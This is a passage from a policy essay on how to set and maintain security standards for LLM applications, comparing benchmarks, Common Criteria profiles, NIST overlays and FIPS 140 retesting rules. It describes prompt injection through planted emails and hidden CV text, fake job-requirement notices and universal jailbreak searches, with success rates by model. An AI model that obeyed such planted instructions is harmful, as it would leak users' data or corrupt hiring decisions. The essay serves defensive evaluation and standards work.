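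A cost figure is more informative when an attack succeeds than when it fails, though. If a team breaks the assistant for $2,000, another attacker with the same skills and access should be able to do the same for about that much. If the team spends $14,000 and finds nothing, the buyer learns only that this method did not work for $14,000. Timm and colleagues' lower bounds exclude adaptive attacks, so they apply to a kind of search that a serious attacker would probably abandon early.

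A buyer learns more from the cost of breaking a system than from its pass rate, as long as the supplier also states what the tester was allowed to try.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

A study could resolve much of the disagreement by testing whether benchmark scores predict how long a product withstands attackers who adapt. One laboratory would score twenty email assistants on a fixed benchmark and keep the scores secret. Several teams would then attack each assistant with the same budget and record how long the first success took. If the assistants with the best scores also took longest to break, that would be good evidence that fixed tests can rank products. If the scores did not predict the times, buyers would have little reason to ask for the scores.

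The researchers would then give the suppliers the benchmark and a few months to improve, and repeat both parts with new teams. This second round matters more, because a score in a procurement contract gives every supplier a reason to raise the score. The benchmark would still be measuring security under that pressure only if the time needed to break the systems rose along with the scores.

The same study would also show whether the time needed to break an assistant is a reliable measure. If separate teams took similar times on the same assistant, a standard could rely on one team's figure. If one team needed an hour and another failed after two weeks, the figure would mostly reflect who did the testing, and a standard would have to require several teams to test each product.

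Existing comparisons don't go this far. Gray Swan's replay reused attacks from its own contest, and the random and expert searches in Timm and colleagues' study drew on the same 67 techniques, so the two results in each comparison had a common source. Records of real break-ins would be the best check, but companies would first have to report them in enough detail to show which product failed and what score it had when the customer bought it.

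## Whether one standard can cover every application

A benchmark could predict perfectly how long email assistants withstand attack and still be useless to a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs, because the two systems fail in different ways. An email assistant fails when it sends a document to the wrong person, while a CV-scoring system fails when hidden text raises a candidate's score. A rule against sending restricted data to unconfirmed recipients might be the most important requirement for the assistant, but the CV-scoring system would meet it automatically because it sends nothing.

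Supporters of a single standard can reply that both failures come from prompt injection, so one requirement could cover both products: text from outsiders must not make an application do anything its user did not ask for. A company with a dozen LLM applications would have one document to learn and one set of records to keep. Suppliers couldn't choose the category with the easiest requirements. The standard would still apply when a product changed category, as a support chatbot does when its developer lets it issue refunds.

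The difficulty is that someone has to work out what the general requirement means for each product:

| Product | What an attacker might want | A suitable safeguard | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support chatbot without tools | Forbidden text, or secrets in the system prompt | Keep secrets out of the system prompt | Jailbreak attempts |
| Email assistant | Company documents | Code that limits who can receive them | A script that issues the attacker's commands |
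| CV-scoring system | A higher score | A separate model call for each CV, and a person who reads the originals | The same CV scored with and without hidden text |

An assessor could derive each row from the general requirement, but a second assessor might derive something different, as with ETSI's provision on withstanding attacks. A profile is a version of the standard for one kind of product, and a profile for CV-scoring systems would settle these choices for all of them. It could also set a pass mark, which would make little sense for all products at once. A recruiter might tolerate hidden text changing one score in a thousand, but a bank would not accept an assistant that sent one payment in a thousand to a thief.

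### Protection profiles in the Common Criteria

Governments faced a similar choice over ordinary security products in the 1990s. The United States, Canada and several European countries had separate criteria for evaluating them, so a company might have to pay for several evaluations of one firewall. These countries merged their criteria into the Common Criteria, which became the international standard ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999.

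The Common Criteria lets requirements vary by product, but draws them from one catalogue and uses a common method of evaluation. Buyers, suppliers or government experts use the catalogue to write a protection profile for one kind of product, such as smart cards or network devices. The profile sets out what the product must protect, the threats it faces, the assumptions about its surroundings, and the requirements that follow. Many catalogue entries have blanks to fill in. The entry on repeated failed logins, for example, leaves open how many failures a product may allow and what it must do next. The product's maker writes a security target, which describes how the product meets the requirements, and a laboratory evaluates the product against that document.

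The scheme's main achievement is mutual recognition. About thirty countries accept its certificates, so a maker can often sell in all of them after one evaluation. In 2014, the members mostly limited recognition to evaluations against jointly written profiles and to lower levels of assurance. Two firewalls evaluated against the same profile are much easier to compare than two whose makers each chose their own requirements.

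Critics complain that evaluations are slow and expensive, and that laboratories spend too much time on documents. A more serious criticism concerns the assumptions in a profile. In 2002, Microsoft obtained a certificate for Windows 2000 at the fourth of seven assurance levels. These levels describe how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product, so a high level does not mean the product can withstand strong attackers. The profile assumed that users were not hostile and that attempts to breach security would be accidental or casual. Jonathan Shapiro, a Johns Hopkins computer scientist, argued in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2003) that the certificate therefore meant very little for a computer connected to the internet.

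A profile for email assistants could repeat this mistake by assuming that all incoming mail comes from trusted senders. A supplier could then pass honestly even though a malicious email from a stranger would still work against its assistant. Everyone who writes a profile should therefore have to follow some common rules, such as treating any text that outsiders can put in front of the model as hostile.

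### NIST's control overlays

NIST is using a similar structure for AI. It starts from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies already use. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue, fills in their values and adds guidance for a particular technology or use. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* argues that the security of an AI system is closely tied to that of the ordinary computers and networks it runs on, and that many organisations already have procedures for applying and assessing these controls, so they would not have to start again for AI.

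The project proposes overlays for five uses: generative AI such as LLM assistants, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and AI development. NIST (2026) outlined the predictive overlay in January. For each control, the overlay would explain when in the system's life the control applies, what the organisation must already have in place, how to adapt the control to AI, and which known attacks it addresses. The entry on least privilege, for example, takes the usual limit on users' access and extends it to models and the software pipelines around them.

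The overlays cover only the extra risks from AI. NIST assumes that an organisation already applies the SP 800-53 controls for systems where a breach would do moderate harm, although it asked reviewers whether this assumption was right. A small recruitment firm that applied only the overlay would have large gaps in its ordinary security.

The recruiter would also have trouble knowing which overlay applies to her. NIST gives CV screening as an example of predictive AI, but her system uses an LLM, which NIST places under generative AI. If it also emailed the candidates, it would be an agent. NIST says organisations can combine overlays, which solves the practical problem but weakens the idea that each product belongs to one kind. It might be easier to write profiles around what a product can do, such as read text from outsiders, open private files or send messages.

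Progress has been slower than planned. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST instead promised the first two volumes by the third quarter, which ended in June, and the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. The volume on agents, which matters most for the email assistant, is last in the planned order.

As of 20 October 2026, the page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project listed only the August 2025 concept paper and the January outline, with no public draft of any overlay. That day's update changed "AI" to "Super Intelligence" in the project's name to comply with an executive order. Organisations will not have to follow the overlays when they appear.

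NIST is also drafting a *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) for AI systems in general. The preliminary draft organises its guidance by the outcomes in NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework, such as protecting systems and detecting attacks. According to Mondaq's legal summary, *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the profile is meant to apply to language models, predictive systems, agents and mixtures of these. An organisation could therefore use the profile to decide what it needs to achieve and an overlay to choose controls for a particular system. This suggests that NIST sees common goals as compatible with separate guidance for different systems.

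### Two broad claims from 2024

An early draft of OWASP's Large Language Model Security Verification Standard, released in 2024, makes one of the clearest claims to universality. Its preface says the standard aims to offer guidelines that "apply universally" and help everyone from developers to vendors secure systems built on LLMs, but it also says there is "no one-size-fits-all security solution".

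These statements are compatible if applications can follow the same guidelines using different solutions. For example, every application can be required to limit its permissions, even though the right permissions differ. But the preface does not explain how anyone established that the guidelines apply universally. It cites the contributors' expertise and includes a request for feedback, but reports no trials on different applications. This evidence is reasonable for a first draft, but it supports only the claim that experts thought the guidelines would be widely useful.

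The World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental organisation, makes a more limited claim for its *Generative AI Application Security Testing and Validation Standard* (2024), which it calls a "comprehensive" framework for applications built on generative AI, with an emphasis on LLMs. Its lead authors and reviewers included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and NIST. The contents list more than fifty subsections, on topics including the choice of model, the text it retrieves, excessive agency and incident response plans.

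Nearly all of these are checks for other people to carry out on their own products. The table of contents lists no section reporting a trial of the standard on several applications, and the opening chapters mention none. The list may well be thorough, but its breadth shows only that its writers thought of many risks. To find out whether the checks work across products, independent assessors would need to apply them to the same few applications and compare their verdicts.

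The academy recognises one limit on how universal a standard can be. It says every application needs its own security testing, even if someone has already tested its underlying model thoroughly. It also warns that testing may be limited or impossible for components from other companies.

### Testing a claim to universality

Anyone who claims that a benchmark is universal should first state the range. A testable version might be:

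> If a product scores below 1% on this benchmark, fewer than 1% of new attacks on it will succeed over the next six months. This applies to any of four named kinds of office application, in any of four named languages, when the attackers are outsiders who can only send documents or email.

To test whether a benchmark's results hold for new kinds of application, its developers have to leave at least one kind out while they build it. Testing on new prompts can only show that the score doesn't depend on the old wording. The developers might build the benchmark on email assistants, support chatbots and coding agents, then publish a prediction of how the same models will rank on security when used to score CVs. A separate team would build and attack the CV-scoring systems. If the prediction failed and the developers changed the benchmark to fit the results, they would need another unused application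 for the next test.

A benchmark should also be tested on models and languages that its developers did not use. One developed on three companies' models should be tested on a fourth company's model, since models from the same company may share weaknesses. One developed in English and French should be tested in a third language, with attacks written by fluent speakers.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose the range covers four models, four applications, four languages, four kinds of attacker and four dates. That gives

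4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations

At 300 clean runs each, the number the email assistant needed for a 1% limit, covering every combination would take

1,024 × 300 = 307,200 runs

and that is before any attacker adapts to the products.

Software could do this many runs for about $31,000 at ten cents each, which a large supplier could easily afford. Building and translating the applications would be harder, and providing skilled attackers would be harder still. At 80 hours per combination, one team would need 81,920 hours, or about 45 years of full-time work for one person. Nobody can run the tests for later dates in advance.

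The results for each combination also need to stay separate. If all 300 attacks succeeded in one combination and none succeeded in any other, the overall success rate would be less than 0.1%, even though a company using that combination would have no protection against any of the attacks.

The tester could do fewer runs by starting from one combination and changing one thing at a time, trying the other three models, then the other three applications, and so on. This requires only 16 combinations and 4,800 runs, but it assumes that each change has roughly the same effect whatever the rest of the combination is. If one model is weak against only one kind of attack, the tester may never try the two together.

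### Results from CV screening

A study of CV screening provides direct evidence against that assumption. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate candidates as no match, a potential match or a strong match for a job. They used 150 pairs of real job advertisements and professional profiles, and hid four kinds of text in each of four places in the CV. The hidden text was an instruction to the model, a list of keywords, an invented job, or a notice that the employer had relaxed its requirements. An attack succeeded if it raised the candidate's rating.

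| Model and setting | Success of a hidden instruction | Success of a fake change to the job requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.6% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 95.9% |

A recruiter who tested only hidden instructions would choose GPT-4o Mini over Claude 3.5 Haiku, but one who tested only fake job requirements would choose Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two GPT-5 Mini rows show the same model with different amounts of reasoning before it answers. A certificate that named only the model would omit the amount of reasoning, and changing that amount raised the success rate of hidden instructions from about 21% to 92%. These models are now old, but a newer model could have the same kind of weakness, so a tester would have to look for it.

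Defences varied just as much in effectiveness. Mu and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to reject any candidate who tried to cheat. This cut the success rate of fake job requirements by 53 percentage points on GPT-4o Mini, but by less than 4 on a version of Qwen3 8B. Compliance with a standard that required this sentence would be easy to check, but the protection would vary greatly between models.

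Mu and colleagues conclude that organisations should test the model they use and not assume that results transfer between models. Their evidence on transfer between applications is weaker. They say defences may be more mature in code review than in CV screening, but their experiments cover only CVs.

One of their results supports a common approach. They trained a model to notice unrelated instructions inserted into general conversations, without using any CVs. The training cut the average success rate of attacks in CV screening from about 42% to 27%, and adding the sentence about cheating cut it to 16%. A defence developed for one use can therefore help in another. But the two defences together also reduced the share of ordinary candidates rated as a match from 46.2% to 26.8%, a problem specific to recruitment. A common standard could require the developer to train the model this way, but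 the recruiter would still need to measure how many good candidates she lost.

### When equal scores mean different things

Even if a standard uses one formula everywhere, the result may not mean the same thing for each product. The attack success rate used by Mu and colleagues is an example. With no attack, a small DeepSeek model rated 34.1% of 463 pairs of jobs and candidates as strong matches, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 1.3% as strong matches. An attack cannot raise those ratings because a strong match is already the top rating. If the same proportions held in the attack tests, the success rate could not exceed 65.9% for the DeepSeek model and 98.7% for Gemini.

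A measured rate of 60% would then mean that about 91% of the candidates who could rise did so on the DeepSeek model, compared with 61% on Gemini. To compare the models fairly, a tester would have to divide the successes by the number of candidates who could rise.

Formatting can also distort a score. Shaik and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model a multiple-choice test of social bias, and it scored almost zero because it often wrote words such as "Okay" instead of choosing a letter. The score is therefore very weak evidence of how biased the model is. They also found that models' rankings differed substantially between safety benchmarks, so a model that ranked high on one could not be assumed to rank high on another.

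Languages raise the same problem. If an assistant ignores a malicious instruction in Swahili, it may have resisted the attack or failed to understand the text. Testers can tell these apart by also measuring how well the assistant carries out ordinary requests in Swahili. They also need to check the attacks, since a literal translation may sound so odd that no real attacker would send it. If a language model grades the replies, testers need to measure its errors in each language.

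In 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes whose members included Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, ran a joint exercise on testing agents, partly in several languages. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests and were less interested in the models' scores. The exercise is useful groundwork for a multilingual standard, but it does not show that an agent that resists attacks in English will resist them in other languages.

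### Whether a benchmark measures what it names

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot measure something like personality directly. Resistance to prompt injection cannot be measured directly either, because a tester can only observe particular attacks and has to infer how the product would handle others.

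In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that their benchmark was valid in this sense. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were disputed.

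The review covered benchmarks of all kinds published up to 2024, so these percentages are not specific to security benchmarks. Authors may also have had evidence they left out of their papers. Still, a regulator should not assume that a published benchmark measures the property named in its title, even if it appeared at a respected conference.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that would help. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same thing should broadly agree, and discriminant validity means that the scores should also separate that thing from others. If AgentDojo and b3 both measure resistance to injection, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Scores on both should agree less closely with scores on a mathematics test. If they agreed just as closely, the two benchmarks might mostly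 be measuring general ability.

Two security tests could still agree because both miss the same weaknesses. Their scores should therefore also predict something outside the tests, such as how long independent attackers take to break a product. The proposed study of twenty email assistants could check this for email, but researchers would have to repeat it with CV-scoring systems before claiming that the benchmark works for both. If they used incident records, they would also need to know how many copies of each product were in use. Otherwise a popular product could look insecure only because more companies had installed it.

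### How little 100 prompts can support

A broad list of risks can easily make a test look broader than it is, as a small study of Llama models shows. *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (Shahin and Alsmadi, 2026) tested ten models on 100 adversarial prompts, ten for each OWASP risk, by asking them whether each prompt was safe. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model trained to classify unsafe content, detected 76%, the highest share. Two general models that Meta had not trained to follow instructions detected none.

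The top models' scores are too close to rank them. The second-best model detected 73%, three prompts fewer than the best, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about six percentage points. The results for individual risks are even less reliable. One model detected all ten prompt injections, but a model that misses a quarter of such attacks would still detect all ten about 6% of the time.

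The scoring also favoured models that tend to answer "unsafe". Since all 100 prompts were adversarial, a model that gave that answer every time would have scored 100%. Shahin and Alsmadi searched each reply for the word "unsafe" and counted anything else as "safe", though they acknowledge that general models do not naturally give such short verdicts. The two models that scored zero may therefore have failed to answer in the expected form.

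Most importantly, the tests did not attack an application. A model that recognises a description of a dangerous action may still be able to carry it out. For example, one of the OWASP risks is a compromised supply chain. A model might correctly label a request to load unverified software as unsafe, but that gives no evidence about whether someone has replaced the model's own file. Its answers also could not show whether an application gives the model excessive agency.

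Shahin and Alsmadi advise against a "one-size-fits-all" approach and describe their benchmark as basic. Their results could help a developer choose which small filters to test further, but they cannot show that any of the models protects an application against the OWASP Top 10.

### Dividing the requirements

A change that helps one kind of application can harm another. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested changes to prompts on three kinds of task, with 30 cases each. Stricter instructions about output format helped two small models extract structured information. But when Commey added general rules to the user's prompt, one model passed only 9 of the 30 cases that required answering from retrieved documents with proper citations, down from 26. The study measured quality, not security, and its samples were small, but it is still a good reason not to put specific prompt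 wording in a standard for every application.

Commey proposes a common core of evidence for all LLM applications: a varied set of test cases, explicit rules for passing, and a record of the exact prompts and model. Applications that retrieve documents also need tests of whether they find the right documents and whether their citations support their answers. Agents also need tests of multi-step tasks, checks on each tool, and a review of irreversible actions.

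A security standard could use the same division. The common part would define terms such as "successful attack", require suppliers to report the model's settings and the number of attempts, and require enforceable limits on what a manipulated model can do. It would also prevent profile writers from assuming that likely attackers are absent. Each profile would name the harm that matters most, the tests and languages required, and the pass mark.

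If every product needed its own profile, there could be too many to manage. Just five optional abilities, such as reading outside text or sending messages, allow 32 combinations. The Common Criteria deals with a similar problem by letting authors add modules to a base profile. For example, makers of network devices that also provide secure remote connections can use the general network device profile with a module for that function.

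A standard for LLM applications could have separate modules for reading text from outsiders, accessing private data and sending messages. But some requirements would have to depend on the combination, because these three abilities together make up Willison's trifecta.

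## How long a result stays valid as models change

An email assistant that passes every module in May can be a different product by July, even if its supplier has not changed the code. The company that hosts the model may have replaced it with a newer one, and the customer may have connected the assistant to a shared calendar. The certificate on the supplier's website would not show either change.

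### What can change under a certificate

A new model may follow a planted instruction that the old one ignored. If the supplier rewrites the system prompt to get shorter summaries, it may accidentally remove a warning about outside text. A new tool can open another route for data to leave, and a new data source can let more people put text in front of the model. If the supplier adjusts a filter to block fewer legitimate emails, the filter may also block fewer attacks.

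An unchanged product can also fail a test it once passed, because someone has published a new attack or a standards body has revised its requirements.

Newer models are not reliably harder to attack. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 and then its successor, Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains the newer model had about as many or more, and random search found more overall. A buyer who relied on the Grok 4.3 results would have been too pessimistic about Grok 4.5 in biology and probably too optimistic about the other domains. The results for Anthropic and OpenAI did carry over, because neither the expert's search nor the random search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors, but confirming this required testing the successors.

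A change of setting can matter as much as a change of model, as GPT-5 Mini's reasoning level did in the CV-screening study.

Not every change affects every result, however. If an assessor replaces the model with a script and confirms that the code blocks outside mail, the finding stays valid when the model changes because it doesn't depend on the model. Adding a calendar tool that can send invitations to strangers would invalidate it. An attack success rate is more fragile, because almost any change to the model, prompt or filters could alter it. A certificate should therefore list what each of its results depends on.

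### A version record for the email assistant

A test result is meaningful only for the combination of versions that the assessor tested. For the email assistant, the record might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Email assistant 3.2, purchasing team's configuration |
| Model | Provider's dated version of 14 April 2026, high reasoning, replies of up to 8,000 tokens |
| System prompt | Version 14, with its hash |
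| Tools | Inbox search 2.1, file search 2.0, send message 1.8 |
| Permissions and data sources | The employee's inbox and the purchasing folders; outside mail only after she confirms the address |
| Filter | Version 5.0, blocking threshold 0.7 |
| Requirements | AISVS v1.0, Level 2; EN 304 223 V2.1.1 |
| Attack test | Office set 2026-1, 300 planted emails, one attempt each, scoring code 1.3 |
| Results | The code blocked the script on all five routes; none of the 300 emails led to an unrelated search |
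| Dates | Test on 11–15 May 2026; attack result expires on 15 November 2026 |

The entry for the model is the hardest to verify. A supplier that stores the model file can compute its hash, but one that uses a hosted model has to trust the provider's version name. Some names always point to the provider's newest model, so a record that used one would soon refer to a model the assessor never tested. ETSI recommends that developers offer operators versioned access and previews of coming changes. An operator can also send the same few hundred prompts every week and investigate if the replies suddenly change.

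The record should also include details that look trivial. Timm and colleagues reported each model's reasoning level, the week of each test, and the caps on reply length, which were 8,192 tokens for some models and 30,000 or 128,000 for others. The 8,192-token cap may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of replies, so it hardly affected the comparison, but readers can judge this only because the researchers reported it.

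### What existing rules require

OWASP locks each release of AISVS in its own folder and does all later work in a new one. It recommends citing requirements with the version in front, so the rule on replacing credentials is v1.0-C9.4.3. If a supplier leaves out the version, readers should assume the citation refers to the latest text. After a new release, a supplier's 2026 claim to meet "C9.4.3" could therefore refer to a requirement that nobody had checked.

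OWASP issues a major version when it changes chapters or sections, but even a minor version can add, remove or materially edit requirements. A product that met v1.0 could therefore fail v1.01, which OWASP is now preparing. The version number identifies which requirements a supplier claimed to meet, but it does not set a deadline for checking again.

ETSI comes closer to a rule on retesting, because provision 5.2.3-3 requires re-running evaluations on released models. A company that moves its assistant to a new model would have to evaluate that model, and another provision requires it to tell employees before the update. When anyone adds or changes a setting, the organisation must also review the resulting threats and risks.

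Provision 5.4.1-2 recommends but does not require that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, and ETSI does not define "major". ETSI also only recommends logging changes to the system prompt and watching for gradual changes in behaviour. A supplier could therefore rewrite the assistant's system prompt, review the risks on paper, run no new attacks and still conform.

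Even a requirement worded with "shall" binds only organisations that claim to conform to the standard, or whose customers or regulators require them to. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw conflicting standards, but that deadline did not oblige any company to follow it. AISVS is also voluntary.

The benchmark makers have published non-binding plans for updates. FAR.AI intends to update its leaderboard with each major model release and to revise the Minimal Standard as attacks and defences improve. A later version may include attacks that adapt to the model's responses. MLCommons still plans a version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark, and Maple and colleagues want that release to generate its prompts with code that others can audit.

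Formal standards also change more slowly than models. ETSI published its requirements as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a European Standard eight months later. The approval procedure alone took three months. Timm and colleagues tested the latest public models from four companies in the week of 29 June 2026. By the week of 13 July, they had newer models to test from three of the four.

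A standard on ETSI's timetable can't sensibly name approved models or list current attacks, but it can set lasting requirements and refer to a separate set of attacks that its maintainer updates more often. The US scheme for validating encryption products already separates its requirements this way.

### FIPS 140 and the problem of patched products

FIPS 140 is the US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that encrypt data and protect keys. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security have run a validation programme since 1995. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and the two agencies review the reports. The current edition, FIPS 140-3, takes its general requirements from an international standard, and NIST lists the approved algorithms in separate publications that it can revise.

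Validation matters to suppliers because US federal agencies that need encryption must use a validated module. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) treats data protected by unvalidated encryption as unencrypted.

A full validation lasts five years, and the manual has different rules for different changes. If a change does not affect security, the laboratory confirms this and the certificate keeps its expiry date. A supplier can use a shorter revalidation if it has changed less than 30% of the security-relevant items in each of several categories. Changing two of ten security services, for example, counts as 20%. The laboratory then reruns a standard set of regression tests, which check that existing functions still work, and the module has to meet the latest guidance. If it passes, it gets a new certificate that lasts five years. Larger changes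 need a full validation.

The 30% rule would not work well for an LLM application, because changing a single setting, the reasoning level, more than quadrupled the success of one attack on GPT-5 Mini. Retesting rules should depend on which part of the product changed rather than how much of it changed.

FIPS 140 has a faster route for repairing a publicly listed vulnerability. The laboratory checks that the supplier has changed nothing else and runs a smaller set of tests. The module need not meet most guidance issued since its original submission. The old version then normally loses its validation. In 2020, under the previous edition of the standard, the programme also waived NIST's fee for these repairs, according to atsec's *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020).

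The laboratory can't test a repair until the supplier finishes it. In the meantime, the certificate covers only the version with the known flaw. A federal agency can keep that validated version, which attackers know how to exploit, or install the repaired one, which is safer but officially counts as providing no protection.

Long queues widen any such gap. In a draft report, NIST (2025) called the validation process "heavily manual" and out of step with the speed of the industry. Lawlor (2025), of the security company Lightship, counted 236 modules in process that September and seven validations issued in August and September. NIST had introduced interim validations, which last two years and involve less government checking, but Lawlor reported that they had not shortened the wait much. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that certification can take 18 to 30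 months and cost more than $200,000.

Those figures describe full validations, not urgent repairs, and the wait has probably shortened since. The programme aimed to clear its queue by mid-2026, and *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) describes efforts over the previous year to reduce the backlog. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process* still listed 198 modules on 10 September 2026, though that total includes modules under active review.

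Developers sometimes release a new version before validation is finished. Geomys, which is taking a cryptographic module for the Go programming language through validation, reported that a new version had shipped with Go 1.26.0 before the validation report was ready to submit. The module had passed its functional tests, but the submission was waiting for a separate certificate. Suppliers of LLM applications may change models several times a year, so they would have to choose between waiting and releasing much more often.

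Automation could shorten the wait. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) report on a NIST project to let organisations test modules using software and send the results directly to NIST. This approach would suit a test that uses a fixed set of planted emails, but not one that needs three teams of human attackers.

The scheme also has a useful way to handle changes in the standard itself. When NIST withdraws an algorithm, it sets a last date for submitting new modules that use the algorithm and sometimes a date on which existing modules move to a "historical" list. It does the same when a whole edition of the standard expires. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* set 22 September 2026 as the last day on which modules validated under FIPS 140-2 would count as active. After that, agencies could keep them only in existing systems. An LLM certificate could use the same categories, so buyers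 could tell an outdated pass from one that an assessor had withdrawn because of a serious flaw.

### Comparing scores when the test changes

A benchmark has to replace its attacks as they leak or become outdated, but then a change in score could come from the product or the test. Exam boards have this problem when they write new questions each year. One solution is to repeat some questions, known as anchor items, from one year to the next. If scores on the repeated questions stay the same but overall scores fall, the new questions are probably harder.

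Suppose a laboratory tests the same version of the email assistant in 2026 and 2027, using 1,000 planted emails each time. In 2027 it reuses 400 of the 2026 emails as anchors and replaces the other 600.

| Planted emails | Successful attacks in 2026 | Successful attacks in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 anchors | 16 (4%) | 16 (4%) |
| 600 others | 24 (4%) | 84 (14%) |
| All 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 100 (10%) |

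The assistant's score, the share of attacks it resisted, fell from 96% to 90%. The anchors show that it is as resistant to the old attacks as before, so the score fell because the new attacks were harder. If the supplier's updated version resists 92% of the 2027 attacks, it is better than the old version, which resisted 90% of them, even though 92% is lower than last year's score of 96%.

The 10% score is still the better guide to the risk a customer faces in 2027, because real attackers can use the new methods too. If the certificate allows at most 5%, the unchanged assistant should lose it, even though the anchors explain why the score changed.

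Anchors work only if suppliers don't learn them. If the success rate on the anchors fell to zero while the rate on new attacks stayed at 14%, the supplier might have trained its model on leaked emails. Keeping the set private helps, but a hosted model's provider receives each email during the test and could store it. The laboratory can limit this by replacing some of the emails in each round, for example a quarter. The fifth round would then share no anchors with the first, so the laboratory could compare them only by linking each round to the next through the emails they share, and the errors from each link would add up.

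Anchors can't connect tests that work in very different ways, such as one that sends single emails and one where the attacker corresponds with the assistant for a week. To switch from one to the other, the laboratory could run both on the same products for perhaps six months. If the success rates of ten products were all higher on the new test by similar amounts, buyers could roughly convert old scores into new ones. If the ranking changed substantially, no simple conversion would work, and the laboratory should start a new series.

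MLCommons has part of such a system, because its jailbreak benchmark keeps version 1.1 of AILuminate as a fixed baseline. Maple and colleagues also propose reporting results on a core group of attack types and keeping the others for research. But one attack type can include both easy and hard prompts, so testers would still need to reuse some prompts in each version, or keep an old model to retest, to show whether the benchmark's difficulty had changed.

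### When to retest

The existing rules suggest a set of triggers for the email assistant:

| Trigger | What to repeat | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model or reasoning level | All fixed attack tests and a sample of ordinary tasks | ETSI's rule on released models; Timm and colleagues' plan to test each major release |
| New system prompt or filter setting | A short attack test, then the full set if results worsen | ETSI's risk review for changed settings |
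| New tool, data source or permission | The search for routes out, the script test, and attacks through the new source | ETSI's risk assessment of permissions |
| A published attack works on the product | The attack and variations on it, then the regression tests | NIST's route for known vulnerabilities |
| New version of the standard or attack set | The changed requirements or attacks, by a published date | NIST's transition dates |
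| Unexplained change in behaviour | The short attack test and a check of every version in the record | ETSI's recommendation to monitor performance |
| Six months without a retest | All fixed attack tests, using the current set | NIST's expiry dates, though much sooner |

The six-month period is a judgement, but five years would clearly be too long to rely on an attack success rate. The laboratory should also compare each update with the version it certified, not with the previous update. Otherwise a supplier could make a large change through ten small ones and never trigger a full retest.

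A supplier should be able to release an urgent repair immediately. For 30 days, the public record could mark the repaired version "retest pending", include the supplier's own test results, and warn customers about the old version. If the supplier missed the deadline, the certificate would lapse. This would avoid a situation where the only certified version has a known flaw.

Frequent retesting could still be too expensive for small firms. At ten cents an attempt, a fixed test of 1,000 planted emails costs $100. Three teams working 80 hours each at $150 an hour cost $36,000. A supplier with $2 million in annual revenue that changed models six times a year and hired the teams every time would spend $216,000 on them, nearly 11% of its revenue. If it ran the fixed test after every change but hired the teams only once a year, it would spend about $36,600, or less than 2%.

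Testing in stages, as FAR.AI did, can further reduce the number of trials. When no combination passed the first stage, a model needed 60,000 trials instead of 540,000. But a short test after a small change can detect only a large loss of security. If 60 planted emails all fail, the laboratory can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 5%.

Expensive retests can also make customers less safe if a small supplier keeps an old model to avoid the cost. Timm and colleagues say that current Claude and GPT models have much more robust safeguards than earlier ones, so a supplier that delayed an update could leave its customers with weaker safeguards.

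Suppliers can design their systems to need less retesting when the model changes. If code prevents the email assistant from sending restricted data to strangers, that protection still holds with a new model, and the yearly test by human attackers may be enough. The CV-scoring system has no such protection for its scores, because they depend on the model's judgement. Its supplier would have a much weaker case for skipping the test by human attackers when it changes models.

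## Who would maintain the standard and who would check compliance

Someone has to decide whether that supplier may skip the test, and the supplier has an interest in the answer. A working standard involves four jobs: writing the requirements, keeping the attack tests secret and current, assessing products, and giving suppliers a reason to comply. One organisation could do all four, but each needs different strengths. A body that many countries trust should write the requirements, while whoever maintains the tests has to work much faster. Assessors need skill and some independence from the supplier, and enforcers need power over suppliers through law, contracts or money.

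### How the payment card industry divides the jobs

The payment card industry has had people doing all four jobs for about twenty years. Its standard, PCI DSS, applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data. Five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, founded a council in 2006 to maintain the standard. The council accredits the firms that assess large merchants and the firms that scan merchants' internet-facing systems for known weaknesses every three months. Most smaller merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire.

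The standard is enforced mainly through contracts. A shop needs a bank to process card payments, and the card companies' rules require that bank to make the shop comply. The card companies can fine the bank, which usually passes the fine on to the shop. A shop that suffers a breach may also have to pay for fraud and replacement cards.

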